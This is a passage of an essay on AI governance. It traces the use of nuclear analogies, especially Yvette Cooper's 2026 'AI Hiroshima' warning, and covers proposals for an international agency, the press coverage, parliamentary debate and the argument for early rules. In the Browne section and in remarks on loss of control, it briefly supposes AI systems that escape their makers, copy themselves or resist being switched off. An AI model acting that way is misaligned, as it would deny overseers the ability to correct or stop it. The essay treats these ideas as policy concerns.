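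Their agency would cover any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, restrict how widely they released a model, and set how securely they had to guard it. Smaller models would be exempt. They thought that tracking compute and energy use might make the scheme practicable. They expected companies to begin voluntarily and individual countries to follow. They wanted the agency to deal only with existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to each country.

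This is much more than the IAEA does. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) explains that the agency's inspectors visit civilian plants to check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to military programmes. They do not tell the United States or Russia how many warheads to build or where to put them. OpenAI's agency would regulate the leaders in the field, including OpenAI. In that respect it is closer to the Atomic Development Authority that Oppenheimer's group designed in 1946 than to the IAEA, which opened in 1957. The Soviet Union and the United States could not agree on the 1946 plan.

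Guterres gave the proposal its most prominent endorsement three weeks later, when he said at the same June press conference in New York that he would favour an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA. Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023) quotes the passage at length. But he added that only the UN's member states could create such an agency, as SBS reported, and that he himself could promise only an advisory body.

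That body published its final report in September 2024 and did not recommend an agency for the time being. It said that states might have to consider an institution with powers of monitoring and enforcement if the risks became more serious. It also recommended an international scientific panel, which the General Assembly set up in 2025. The panel's warning about catastrophic outcomes supported Cooper in July 2026. So far, the campaign for an IAEA for AI has produced this panel, which writes reports, but no agency.

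When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, he called for an international institution and offered the IAEA as a guide, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). As its title suggests, the article argues that he chose the wrong model.

In July 2026, a week after Cooper's essay, Hassabis proposed a more American arrangement, a watchdog funded by the industry, staffed by technical experts and overseen by the US government. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that it would review frontier models before release and coordinate an industry-wide response if serious risks appeared. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei published plans around the same time. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body,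 though *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they disagreed about Washington's role.

One can read this as the sequence OpenAI laid out in 2023, in which countries act before any international agency exists. But an American regulator cannot let countries check on each other, which is what made the IAEA worth imitating. Chinese officials would have no more reason to trust it than Stalin had to trust inspectors working under an American plan.

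The company leaders still call for international cooperation. On 23 September Altman and Amodei made that appeal at the United Nations, warning of losing control of AI systems and of the systems falling into the wrong hands. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported both their appeal and an objection from Trump. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman suggested at the end of November that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase. Their 2023 article had suggested a similar idea, an agreed cap on how fast the most advanced AI could improve each year.

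Brockman's career shows how easily one person can be involved in different uses of the comparison. In 2023 he co-wrote the proposal for an IAEA for AI. In February 2025 he stood next to Wright at Oak Ridge while Wright announced Manhattan Project 2. He was there for a day-long event at which government scientists tried out AI models, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. In 2026 he was asking for limits again. He may see no contradiction, since a company can want its country to lead and also want everyone to accept limits. The American government also wanted both in 1946, but the Soviet Union did not believe that it did.

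### Acting before the disaster

Musk made the argument about timing long before Cooper did, though without mentioning Hiroshima. In July 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a rare case in which regulation had to be proactive, because by the time governments reacted it would be too late. OpenAI added the nuclear comparison in a 2023 article, writing, "Given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive," and giving nuclear energy as a familiar example of such a technology. The example is historically weak, because nuclear regulation was reactive for much of its history, but OpenAI was arguing about how such a technology ought to be governed.

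The closest precedent for Cooper's essay came from another foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg of Austria. On 29 April 2024 he opened a conference in Vienna on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human involvement. "This is the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation!" he said, and he called for international rules to guarantee human control over life-and-death decisions. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, quotes his warning that the "preventative window for such action is closing". Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* describes the conference as the largest meeting on the subject outside the UN, with 144 states attending.

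People often use "Oppenheimer moment" to mean an inventor's regret after the event, but Schallenberg seems to have meant the period when a weapon exists but has not yet spread, and governments can still decide how to use it. For Oppenheimer's bomb, that period lasted three weeks. For autonomous weapons it was a little longer, but still short by Schallenberg's account, since he expected them to fill the world's battlefields soon.

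His conference ended without agreement on what to do. Most of the states there, including Austria, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, preferably through the UN General Assembly. Others wanted to stay with a UN expert group that had been discussing the weapons for ten years. That group works by consensus, so Russia and the United States, which opposed binding limits, had been able to block progress. Britain also preferred the expert group, and Klare lists it with the United States as a supporter of voluntary restraint. Britain, under its previous, Conservative government, therefore gave little support the last time a European foreign minister invoked the atomic bomb to call for preventive rules.

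A few months later, Klyman and Piliero came even closer to Cooper's wording. They end their essay by noting that nuclear governance was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hoping that policymakers will regulate AI "without needing to experience a similar catastrophe". This is almost exactly her argument, including its simplified history. But most of their essay explains why copying nuclear arms control would fail for AI.

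In June 2026, weeks before Cooper's essay appeared, Des Browne combined the claim about timing with the claim about danger. Browne was Labour's defence secretary from 2006 to 2008 and spent much of his later career on nuclear disarmament. On retiring from the House of Lords, he wrote *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* as a guest article for RUSI, a defence institute in London. He called superintelligence a threat "analogous in scale to that of nuclear war", and in one respect worse, because a nuclear weapon cannot copy itself, improve itself or resist being switched off.

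Browne recalls that before the first atomic test, some scientists feared the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. He says today's leading AI scientists are reporting the opposite, because they see no technical means of controlling systems more intelligent than people. He concludes that the threat they describe is greater than the one in 1945 and that politicians have a duty to listen.

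The contrast is effective but a little unfair to both sides. The physicists of the 1940s could calculate the danger because they understood the reactions involved. Nobody can calculate whether a superintelligent system would obey its makers, so Browne is comparing a calculation with expert judgement about an unsolved problem. That judgement may well be right, and it would be reckless to justify building something by saying its danger can't be calculated. But Bohr and the Franck group would have been a better precedent. Their warnings were about politics and went unheeded, so they support his point about the duty to listen much more directly.

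He makes the unusually specific proposal that Britain prohibit the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. Britain could take the first step without agreement from Washington or Beijing, and it would have some effect because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. On its own, a British ban would do little to stop the same work in California.

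### "AI Hiroshima" before Cooper

The phrase "AI Hiroshima" was in use on LessWrong, an internet forum where people discuss the risks of AI, years before headline writers attached it to Cooper. A post called *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)* was prompted by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that making powerful AI safe was lethally difficult. The post asked whether the United States and the Soviet Union would have been more likely to fight a nuclear war if nobody had ever dropped an atomic bomb on a city. Its author, who admitted to having done no extensive research, thought they would have been, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown leaders on both sides what they would be inflicting and what might happen to their own cities.

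Later in the post, the author asked whether an AI disaster that humanity survived would make a final one less likely, and if so, what the least bad version might be. The suggestions included an AI options trader that crashes the world's financial system and a strawberry-picking robot that tears off people's noses. The author stressed that this was not a policy proposal. If such a disaster did happen, the author would see only a "(dim) silver lining" and become slightly more hopeful about the long run.

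In her essay, Cooper worries that governments will wait for a disaster before they agree on anything, while the post considers whether a disaster would at least teach them something. Cooper credits Hiroshima with leading to agreements, and the post credits it with discouraging anyone from using the bomb again. The history fits the post's account better, because no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, whereas the first serious attempt at an agreement collapsed within sixteen months. But fear of retaliation is a large part of the reason for that restraint, and an AI developer who releases an unsafe model faces nothing comparable.

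Cooper probably didn't get the idea from LessWrong. Her phrase, "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima", is an obvious enough one for anyone who starts from the nuclear precedent.

In 2023, the G7 group of rich democracies held its summit in Hiroshima, the political home of Japan's then prime minister, Fumio Kishida. The leaders agreed there to start talks on generative AI, which they named the Hiroshima AI Process after the host city. The name was not a comparison with nuclear weapons or an argument about when to regulate AI.

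On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its eleven actions include testing for risks before and after release, such as the risk that a model helps someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They also include reporting what systems can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents and protecting models from theft. The code is voluntary and carries no penalties.

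It has since grown into a reporting scheme. Kishida launched a group of supporting countries in May 2024, which passed fifty members the following year. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a questionnaire in which developers describe how they follow the code. About twenty organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The OECD publishes the answers but does not inspect the organisations.

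The process was a small preventive success, since governments wrote the code without a disaster to prompt them. But Cooper's essay implies that it was not enough. The process also leaves out China, the country she most needs besides the United States. China is not in the G7 but did attend Bletchley, which makes Bletchley the more useful precedent for her.

### Cooper's version

Cooper has most in common with Schallenberg. Both were serving foreign ministers who used the atomic bomb to argue for early rules, and both wanted governments, rather than companies, to agree on them. But Schallenberg was talking about one class of weapon, while Cooper meant AI in general, including its uses in medicine and industry. Their countries also differ. Austria is neutral, has no nuclear weapons and has campaigned for disarmament for years. Britain helped to build the first atomic bombs, consented to their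 use and still has a nuclear arsenal. Ministers from such countries less often cite nuclear history as a warning about acting too late. Wright, who also served in the government of a nuclear power, used the same history to argue for speed.

Cooper's choice of event is also unusual. Most of the other comparisons refer to a physicist, a laboratory or an agency, all of which an audience can admire, while Cooper named the bombed city. This makes her comparison harder to hear as a call to win something, but the headlines about her warning showed that it is very easy to hear as a claim about how many people AI will kill.

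Browne and OpenAI's 2023 article warn of AI systems that escape human control and could end humanity. If humanity ended, nobody would be left to write rules afterwards, so anyone who accepts the danger must also accept that the rules have to come first. Cooper's examples were instead terrorists, criminals and hostile states. They could cause a terrible disaster with AI, but governments would very likely survive it and could then legislate. She therefore has to show that rules made beforehand would be better, or would save enough lives to be worth agreeing on while the danger is still partly a forecast.

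## How the warning was reported and received

The Guardian published its interview with Cooper on 5 July, the day before her essay came out, under a headline about a "Hiroshima"-style threat to humanity. Journalists elsewhere could therefore read the newspaper's summary of her comparison before the essay itself. Several repeated the summary, and it soon spread more widely than her own sentence.

### How the claim changed

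The Guardian's headline presented Cooper's claim about timing as a claim about danger. That reading has some basis, since warning against waiting for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima implies that one is possible. But the phrase "Hiroshima-style threat" does not appear in the passages that the press quoted from her essay and interview. The British site of GMX, a German web portal, put only the word "Hiroshima" in quotation marks in its headline and quoted her full sentences further down.

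In China the claim about timing disappeared. On the afternoon of 6 July the technology site IT Home published *英国外交大臣库珀警告* ("British foreign secretary Cooper warns", 2026). The rest of the headline described AI as the biggest security challenge of the next ten years, which was close to her words. But in the article itself, IT Home credited the Guardian and wrote that without international rules the threat from AI would be comparable to the American bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

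A little over an hour later, another technology site, TechWeb, moved the comparison into its headline. The headline began *英外交大臣发严厉警告* ("British foreign secretary issues stern warning", 2026) and continued, in translation, "harm from out-of-control AI comparable to Hiroshima nuclear blast". Two days later, China.com's military channel (2026) reused the headline almost unchanged. Neither IT Home nor TechWeb included Cooper's sentence about not waiting, or her claim that nuclear agreement came only after the bomb.

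TechWeb also changed the kind of danger. Cooper's examples were terrorists, criminals and hostile states, while "out-of-control AI" suggests a system that has escaped its makers. TechWeb also reported that she called for universally binding rules, which is more than she asked for in the news agencies' quotes. Chinese diplomats presumably read the original, but Chinese readers who relied on these reports got the impression that a British minister thought AI was as bad as the atomic bomb and wanted Beijing and Washington to take charge of it.

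CNN Indonesia ran a similar headline, *Ancaman AI Tanpa Regulasi Disebut Setara Tragedi Bom Hiroshima* (2026), which means "Threat of AI without regulation called equal to Hiroshima bomb tragedy". In Thailand, the news site RYT9 (2026) carried an agency report whose headline combined the two claims that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons and that the world must control it before it is too late. The report quoted Cooper accurately, so only people who stopped at the headline would have been misled.

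Other editors led with her call for global rules on AI. The Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik ran a report from the national news agency, PAP, under the title *Apel o globalne reguły w sprawie AI* ("Appeal for global rules on AI", 2026), and quoted the passage on Hiroshima in full. The Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk (2026) reported the British foreign minister's call for global regulation of AI and left Hiroshima out of the headline.

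The Ukrainian site InternetUA cited the Guardian interview in *Загроза десятиліття* ("Threat of the decade", 2026) but did not repeat the Guardian's emphasis. Its headline was about international control, and a line beneath fairly summarised Cooper's argument by explaining that people had recognised the nuclear danger only after Hiroshima.

In the United Arab Emirates, The National also overstated the warning, although its headline did not mention Hiroshima. It published *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026), but Cooper had written that AI could become that challenge. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East used both versions of the Hiroshima comparison, writing in its headline that the world cannot wait for an "AI Hiroshima" and in its opening sentence of a "Hiroshima-level threat".

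The same change occurred in an AI-generated summary on the OECD's monitor of news about harm from AI. In the summary, Cooper warns of "catastrophic risks comparable to nuclear weapons". The monitor logged the warning as *UK Foreign Secretary Warns of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* and classified it as a hazard, its category for plausible future harm, rather than an incident, because nobody had been hurt. The OECD asks readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

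"Hazard" is an odd label for a magazine essay. Cooper was describing possible dangers without creating a new one. Researchers who count the monitor's entries to learn whether AI is becoming more dangerous would need to exclude warnings like hers, or they would partly be measuring how often politicians talk about the subject.

### Parliament

The headline reached the House of Commons within three days. On 8 July Neil Duncan-Jordan, a backbencher in Cooper's own Labour Party, opened a debate on AI's effects on society. Beyond the Vote's *Societal Impact of AI* (2026) reproduces his speech, in which he attributed the Guardian's wording to Cooper, saying that "even the Foreign Secretary" had described AI as "a Hiroshima-style threat to humanity unless global rules are put in place".

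Duncan-Jordan cited Cooper to show how widespread concern about AI had become, after giving a figure on workers' fears for their jobs and before attacking the power of technology companies. The debate was mostly about employment, tax, schools and Britain's dependence on American firms. James Frith, the minister who replied, did not mention Cooper or Hiroshima.

Frith's reply is still relevant to Cooper's argument. He told MPs that the government's principle was to regulate AI "at the time of deployment or at use". He cited ministers' confrontation with Elon Musk's company X, after its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of people without their consent, as an example of firm action. Ministers were responding there to harm already done, whereas two days earlier Cooper had asked the rest of the world to write its rules beforehand. A government could consistently want treaties for catastrophes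 and ordinary law for everything else, but nobody in the government seems to have explained the two positions that way.

Several MPs made arguments like Cooper's without referring to her. Damian Hinds, a Conservative former education secretary, complained that British regulators require proof of harm before they act. "The evidence will not come before the harm," he said, and wanted a precautionary approach to protecting children from chatbots. His Conservative colleague Sir John Hayes recalled that Parliament had taken 25 years to accept that the internet needed regulation.

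Anneliese Dodds, a former development minister, came closest to Cooper's subject. She wanted Britain to use its G20 presidency to revive the global co-ordination that began at Bletchley, which she said had "effectively stalled since". Cooper had cited Bletchley as proof that Britain could bring countries together. On Dodds's account, Britain started that co-ordination but failed to sustain it, which is a serious problem for a plan that depends on Britain's ability to convene other countries. Dodds suggested working with EU countries and with others "from India to Brazil", an approach that would not have to begin with Washington and Beijing.

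On 16 July the House of Lords briefly discussed AI legislation, and nobody mentioned the foreign secretary's warning from ten days earlier. One peer accused the government of a "wait and see" attitude and added that AI "also sees, but it does not wait". Another, worried about warfare, said the subject needed an international approach and that some of Britain's adversaries would ignore any rules.

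This gave the minister an obvious opening to cite Cooper. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister spoke instead about a recent meeting at which several countries' AI institutes had compared methods for testing models. She said the work would "build tangible international consensus to mitigate AI risks". Shared testing methods may well prove useful to a future agreement, but they fall well short of the agreement between the great powers that Cooper wanted. If Cooper's essay had begun a co-ordinated government campaign, ministers would probably have repeated its main message when they had the chance.

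### Direct replies

Few commentators responded to Cooper directly. The Next Web did, and was mostly sympathetic. It called agreement between the United States and China "the catch" in her plan. It also read her essay partly as a bid to keep her job in a Burnham government, but said her central point "stands on its own".

Statement, an English-language outlet, discussed the analogy more fully in *British Foreign Secretary Warns of Hiroshima Moment for AI*. It argued that AI is "far from being an atomic bomb", and that the risk comes from AI changing the strategic situation faster than politics, law and international institutions can react. This correction is friendly to Cooper's warning, because slow institutions have more reason to start early whether or not the eventual harm resembles Hiroshima. Later in the article, though, Statement partly returned to the nuclear comparison by likening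 AI that is hard to stop to a chain reaction. It also grouped Cooper with people who want a moratorium on AI, which she is not known to have requested.

Statement raised one objection of its own, that governments might use AI rules to shut much of the public out of lawful uses of the technology, including experimental ones. Cooper's guardrails were too vague to show whether they would do this. Rules that required testing before release would mostly burden developers, while rules about who may use the strongest models could exclude a great many people. The worry was plausible, because the American order against Anthropic in June had just cut British users off from two leading models without any international agreement.

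The sharpest criticism came from eaarthnet, a minor Substack newsletter. *The Real Hiroshima Risk* argued that Cooper was right about the danger but wrong about who was causing it. It described the greater threat as "the corporate enclosure of intelligence itself", with technology companies working closely with governments and gathering the means to shape what people know and decide. It said the companies had trained their models on material that billions of people had produced, without their consent. It also argued that safety rules would protect the companies by hindering open and independent alternatives, and that stronger international oversight would leave the same states and firms in control. It favoured AI that outsiders can audit and communities can run for themselves.

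The newsletter uses Hiroshima better than most of the headlines did. A state used advanced science to destroy the city for its own strategic ends, which gives readers reason to ask why states should be trusted as guardians. Cooper's phrase about "the wrong hands" leaves this out, since it implies that the bomb was in the right hands in August 1945.

The author is less fair to Cooper. The newsletter presents her as warning of a danger "on the scale of Hiroshima" from runaway AI, but she had spoken of people misusing AI. Misuse is also the main problem with the author's remedy. If anyone can run powerful models on their own computer, companies lose some control, but extremists and criminal groups can use the same models. The newsletter does not say how communities would deal with that. Not every international rule would help the large companies, either. A requirement to let outside inspectors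 test frontier models, for instance, would fall mainly on the few firms that build them.

The concern about concentrated power extended well beyond the newsletter. In the Commons debate, Duncan-Jordan had attacked "a cartel of technology giants" and called for co-operatives and other forms of democratic ownership. Clive Lewis, another Labour MP, warned against handing vast power to a few individuals, corporations or "even the Chinese Communist party". Duncan-Jordan, however, treated Cooper's warning as support for his cause, and at the end of the debate said democratic control would require global regulation.

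There was very little response beyond these replies. Statement's undated article reported "no international response", and no government seems to have answered Cooper since. The leading AI companies do not appear to have replied either, although Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all published their own regulatory plans that month. Her essay also set off no visible argument in the opinion pages of the British press.

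Other governments probably didn't respond partly because she was about to leave office. A foreign ministry gains nothing by responding to a colleague who may be gone in a fortnight. She had also given them nothing definite to accept or refuse. A draft text, an invitation to a summit or even a list of three principles would have forced officials in Washington or Beijing to form a view.

### Hiroshima

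Hiroshima's officials and the survivors of the bombing have the strongest claim to comment on the comparison. They do not seem to have answered Cooper publicly, though a remark in a local Japanese newspaper could easily have gone unnoticed abroad.

Hiroshima marked the 81st anniversary of the atomic bombing one month after Cooper's essay appeared. At the ceremony, Mayor Kazumi Matsui read the City of Hiroshima's *Peace Declaration* (2026). It begins with countries that use nuclear weapons "as tools of intimidation", then covers the NPT review conference, which had just failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Matsui blamed political leaders who accuse others to justify themselves. The prefecture's governor, Mika Yokota (2026), called for the abolition of nuclear weapons and quoted Shigeaki Mori, a survivor who had died earlier in the year, as saying that the tragedy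 of an atomic bombing has no national borders.

None of this was addressed to Cooper, but it fits poorly with her account of nuclear history. In her essay, she presents Hiroshima as the start of nuclear agreement, and that agreement as an achievement for AI diplomats to copy. Matsui complained that governments ignore their obligations under the most important nuclear agreement. Jiji Press' *Hiroshima, Nagasaki to Urge Trust-Building, Nuclear Abolition* (2026) had reported beforehand that he and the mayor of Nagasaki would both stress the need for trust between countries. An AI agreement would also need that trust, including long after it was signed.

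### The phrase and the theme after July

British politicians kept returning to Cooper's theme, though mostly when warning about a different danger. At the end of July, more than 125 lawmakers were backing a campaign by the pressure group ControlAI for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, interviewed one of its leaders, the Labour peer Luciana Berger. She wanted "guardrails put in place" and said that global regulation, however difficult, "must urgently be the goal". Her view was similar to Cooper's, but neither Berger nor Ahmed mentioned Cooper.

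On 30 November Burnham, by then prime minister, told a committee of senior MPs that nations must urgently unite behind one principle, that humans always retain control over AI systems. The government published his remarks as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He went further than Cooper by naming a principle for countries to agree on, but it would do little about the dangers she had listed, because a terrorist who uses AI to plan an attack is a human in full control of the system.

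The phrase resurfaced on 23 August, seven weeks after Cooper's warning, when the historian Timothy Garton Ash titled an issue of his newsletter *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026). He wrote it in Silicon Valley, where the experts he met expected AI to begin training its own successors within a couple of years, and in the subtitle he told readers that they should fear superintelligence. Garton Ash used the phrase to ask whether disaster was already on its way, while Cooper had used Hiroshima to argue about when governments should act. He may have taken the phrase from coverage of Cooper or arrived at it independently, as the LessWrong author had done years earlier.

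## The case for agreeing rules before a disaster

Cooper argued for early rules mainly by pointing to nuclear history, which supports her less well than she supposed. There is a better argument that does not need Hiroshima at all:

1. The first AI disaster may be very large, and some of the damage may be impossible to undo.
2. International rules take years to agree, and more years to put into practice.
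3. Governments that start only after a disaster will be short of time and information, and will write worse rules.
4. Governments should therefore start now.

The first premise matters most, because governments regulate most technologies only after they cause harm, and this often works. The law professor Edward Parson notes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up. He counts such late clean-ups as successes only if the environment does not collapse suddenly or permanently before the rules catch up. An engineered virus would not allow for that delay, because it would keep spreading after governments had understood their mistake. Browne, writing for RUSI, expected no second chance with superintelligence either.

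The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a similar reason for signing the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. "With AI, we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes," he wrote. More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, which urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. By early December governments had not done so. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) used the word "surrender" for a plan to govern AI only after catastrophes.

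The premise is only that the first disaster may be very large. First accidents with a new technology are often small, and governments could learn from a small one with relatively little harm. Anyone who is sure that AI's first accident will be small can ignore the rest of the argument, but it is hard to see what would justify that certainty.

Plenty of evidence supports the second premise. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, notes that the European Union's AI Act took three years from proposal to adoption, and that lawmakers had to change it hurriedly when systems like ChatGPT appeared. It took that long even though the EU already had a parliament, courts and a procedure for making law. UN talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty after twelve years. Yet one expert surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) said that many people thought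 the AI Act came too quickly.

The third premise is plausible but less secure. Social Cyber's *Navigating the AI Policy Crisis* (2026), the notes from a July 2026 workshop, includes the point that crises can erode accountability and make governments' decisions worse, though the organisers did not claim that all participants agreed. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and was still arguing over its surveillance powers more than a decade later. But after Chernobyl, governments quickly agreed two sensible conventions, on warning neighbouring countries and sending help, partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident.

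Chernobyl therefore supports a modest version of the conclusion, that drafting the rules should start now. This demands less than signing them now, and it would be worthwhile even if governments refused to sign anything until after a disaster.

### An agency without Washington or Beijing

On the day Cooper's essay appeared, Singapore's Straits Times published *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026), which made much the same argument and also proposed an institution. Simon Chesterman, an early advocate of an IAEA for AI, wrote it with Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist. Both had worked with the UN's advisory body on AI. They warn that the first crisis might be a cyber-attack, a financial shock, a biological incident or a sudden loss of jobs. They write that if governments wait for that crisis before building serious international institutions,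 "we will already have failed".

Chesterman and Hall timed the article for that week's first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva where every country had a seat. Four days earlier, Sam Altman had called for a US-led forum in the Financial Times without mentioning the UN. They thought his forum was better than nothing, but objected to leaving AI governance to a few companies and powerful states.

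The proposed International Artificial Intelligence Agency would keep a shared body of evidence about AI and support common standards for testing models, reporting incidents and monitoring. It would also help governments strengthen their regulators and give countries a place to share information about the risks of frontier models. It would not govern AI for the world or license every model. Government institutes in several countries already work together on how to measure and test AI systems, and the agency would provide a permanent institution for that work.

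This agency would be much weaker than the inspectorate OpenAI described in 2023. Nothing on Chesterman and Hall's list would let it stop a company from training a dangerous model. It would give governments information and leave them to act on it. Its limited mandate makes it easier to create, but also means it would prevent a disaster only if governments with power over the developers used its findings.

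Chesterman and Hall would begin without the United States and China if necessary, because they think waiting for everyone would mean paralysis. They accept that both countries are "indispensable in the long run" but say they "should not be permitted to hold the entire process hostage". They would start with willing governments, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies, and name Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as countries that could build momentum. They also reject the idea that China is the main obstacle. In their view, every government has the same problem because private companies develop AI with very little public oversight.

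Cooper and Krasodomski, by contrast, both made American and Chinese participation a condition. Whether it is necessary depends on the task. Singapore and Switzerland can agree on how to test a model without anyone's permission, but they can't make a company in California act on the result. The organisers of the Global Call cite the 1997 treaty against landmines as proof that middle powers can make binding rules without the biggest military powers. But landmines mostly endanger people where they are laid, whereas a dangerous model from a country outside the agreement could harm people anywhere.

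Chesterman himself doubts whether governments will act in time. In October, three months after the article with Hall, he wrote that major change in global institutions "requires crisis", and recalled that governments discussing AI at a UN summit in 2024 had no appetite for anything ambitious and lacked the money for it. These doubts are consistent with his view that governments ought to act early. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) starts from the premise that they usually don't.

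### An illustrative calculation

Simple arithmetic shows how valuable early rules could be. Nobody knows the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, but suppose for illustration that it is a constant 2 per cent. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is then 0.98 to the power of ten, or 81.7 per cent, which leaves an 18.3 per cent chance of at least one.

| What governments do | Chance of a catastrophe within ten years |
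| --- | --- |
| Adopt no rules | 18.3% |
| Adopt rules now that cut the yearly chance by a tenth | 16.6% |
| Adopt rules now that halve the yearly chance | 9.6% |
| Wait five years, then adopt rules that halve it | 14.0% |
| Cut it by a tenth now, then halve it after five years | 13.2% |

Reactive rules are not in the table because they cannot change the first row. Even good ones reduce only the chance of a second catastrophe. If the first one would be bad enough, that is a decisive reason to act early.

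The table gives less support to the view that any early rule is better than none. Rules that halve the danger remove 8.7 percentage points over the decade, while rules that cut it by a tenth remove only 1.7, about a fifth as much. The stronger rules could arrive eight years late and still match the weaker ones adopted at once, with a danger of 16.6 per cent over the decade in both cases. The comparison would favour waiting even more if the yearly danger started low and rose as the systems improved, because the years of delay would be the safer ones. The table also leaves out what the rules cost, and a government might reasonably spend much more to remove 8.7 points than to remove 1.7.

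So it matters a great deal whether governments can write good rules this early.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave a reason to think that people cannot agree rules before a disaster. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote in *The Social Control of Technology*, as quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive and slow.

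The first part of the trap is that a new technology's effects are hard to know in advance, because they depend on how people will end up using it. The second is that the technology becomes hard to control once companies, workers and customers have arranged their affairs around it, because they then have an interest in keeping it as it is.

Lawmakers have regulated new technologies too early before. Chesterman cites a 1984 American computer-fraud law under which, read literally, people could be jailed for sharing a password with a spouse. He also says that the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a 2001 moratorium. The drafters of the EU's AI Act sorted systems mainly by use, and then had to deal with models that people used for nearly everything.

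With AI, governments face two problems at once. Systems that could escape their developers' control are still partly a forecast, so rules written for them now might not fit. Meanwhile, companies and public services already rely on ordinary AI products. In *G7 France*, a collection for the 2026 summit at Évian, Chris Alden of the London School of Economics and a colleague warn that common standards will cause more disruption and meet fiercer resistance as dependence on particular companies' systems grows. A government that waits for certainty about the newest systems will therefore find it harder to regulate the products already in use.

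Collingridge thought the dilemma could be eased by controls that change as evidence comes in, and later writers have mostly followed him. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests keeping rules flexible and studying possible futures before they arrive. Parson asks for controls that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect, and would give technically competent bodies more authority to do so. He acknowledges that these bodies would make decisions that elected lawmakers now make. Companies that lose out from those decisions would want a way to appeal.

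The last row of the table shows that governments would do better to adopt a weak rule now and a strong one in five years than to wait five years for the strong rule. The gain is under one percentage point, though it could be larger if the weak rule required developers to report what they found and so made the strong rule possible sooner. The early rule could also do harm if politicians treated it as sufficient.

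Treaties are much harder to revise than domestic regulations, because every government usually has to ratify the change. The 1987 Montreal Protocol avoids this by letting its parties vote to tighten the schedule for cutting chemicals that damage the ozone layer, with no new ratifications needed. Its first version required only a partial cut in the main chemicals, but within a few years the parties had moved to a complete phase-out. An AI treaty could similarly fix the principle and leave the technical thresholds to a body that meets every year. Scientists had found the Antarctic ozone hole two years before the protocol, so it was not purely preventive, but most of the harm they feared still lay ahead.

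Nuclear power is a more surprising success. Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma at its worst, yet Parson counts it among the risks that countries have managed well. He cites estimates of no radiation deaths from Three Mile Island in 1979 and about 4,000 eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl, which is terrible but far below what people had feared. Engineers could not calculate every way a reactor might fail, but they could add several layers of protection because there were few reactors, competent organisations ran them and hardly anyone disputed the need for strict control.

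Frontier AI is partly like this. A small number of companies train the most capable models, so regulators would have few places to watch. Use of the models is harder to watch because it involves enormous numbers of people with different purposes. Parson puts AI among the hardest cases for this sort of reason. The term "AI" covers so many activities that a rule aimed at all of them will catch harmless ones and miss dangerous ones.

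### Rules that came before the harm

Governments may still refuse to agree on even sensible rules until something has gone wrong. The Global Call's organisers answer this with a list of treaties, but several came after great harm. Armies had used poison gas in the First World War and landmines had maimed people for decades before governments banned either. Five other cases are closer to what Cooper wants.

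The Antarctic Treaty, the oldest of these treaties, was signed in December 1959 by twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union. Nobody had tested a nuclear weapon or fought a war in Antarctica, although Argentine forces had fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay in 1952. The treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. It leaves rival territorial claims unsettled, and under Article IV nothing a country does while the treaty is in force strengthens or weakens its claim (United Nations, 1961).

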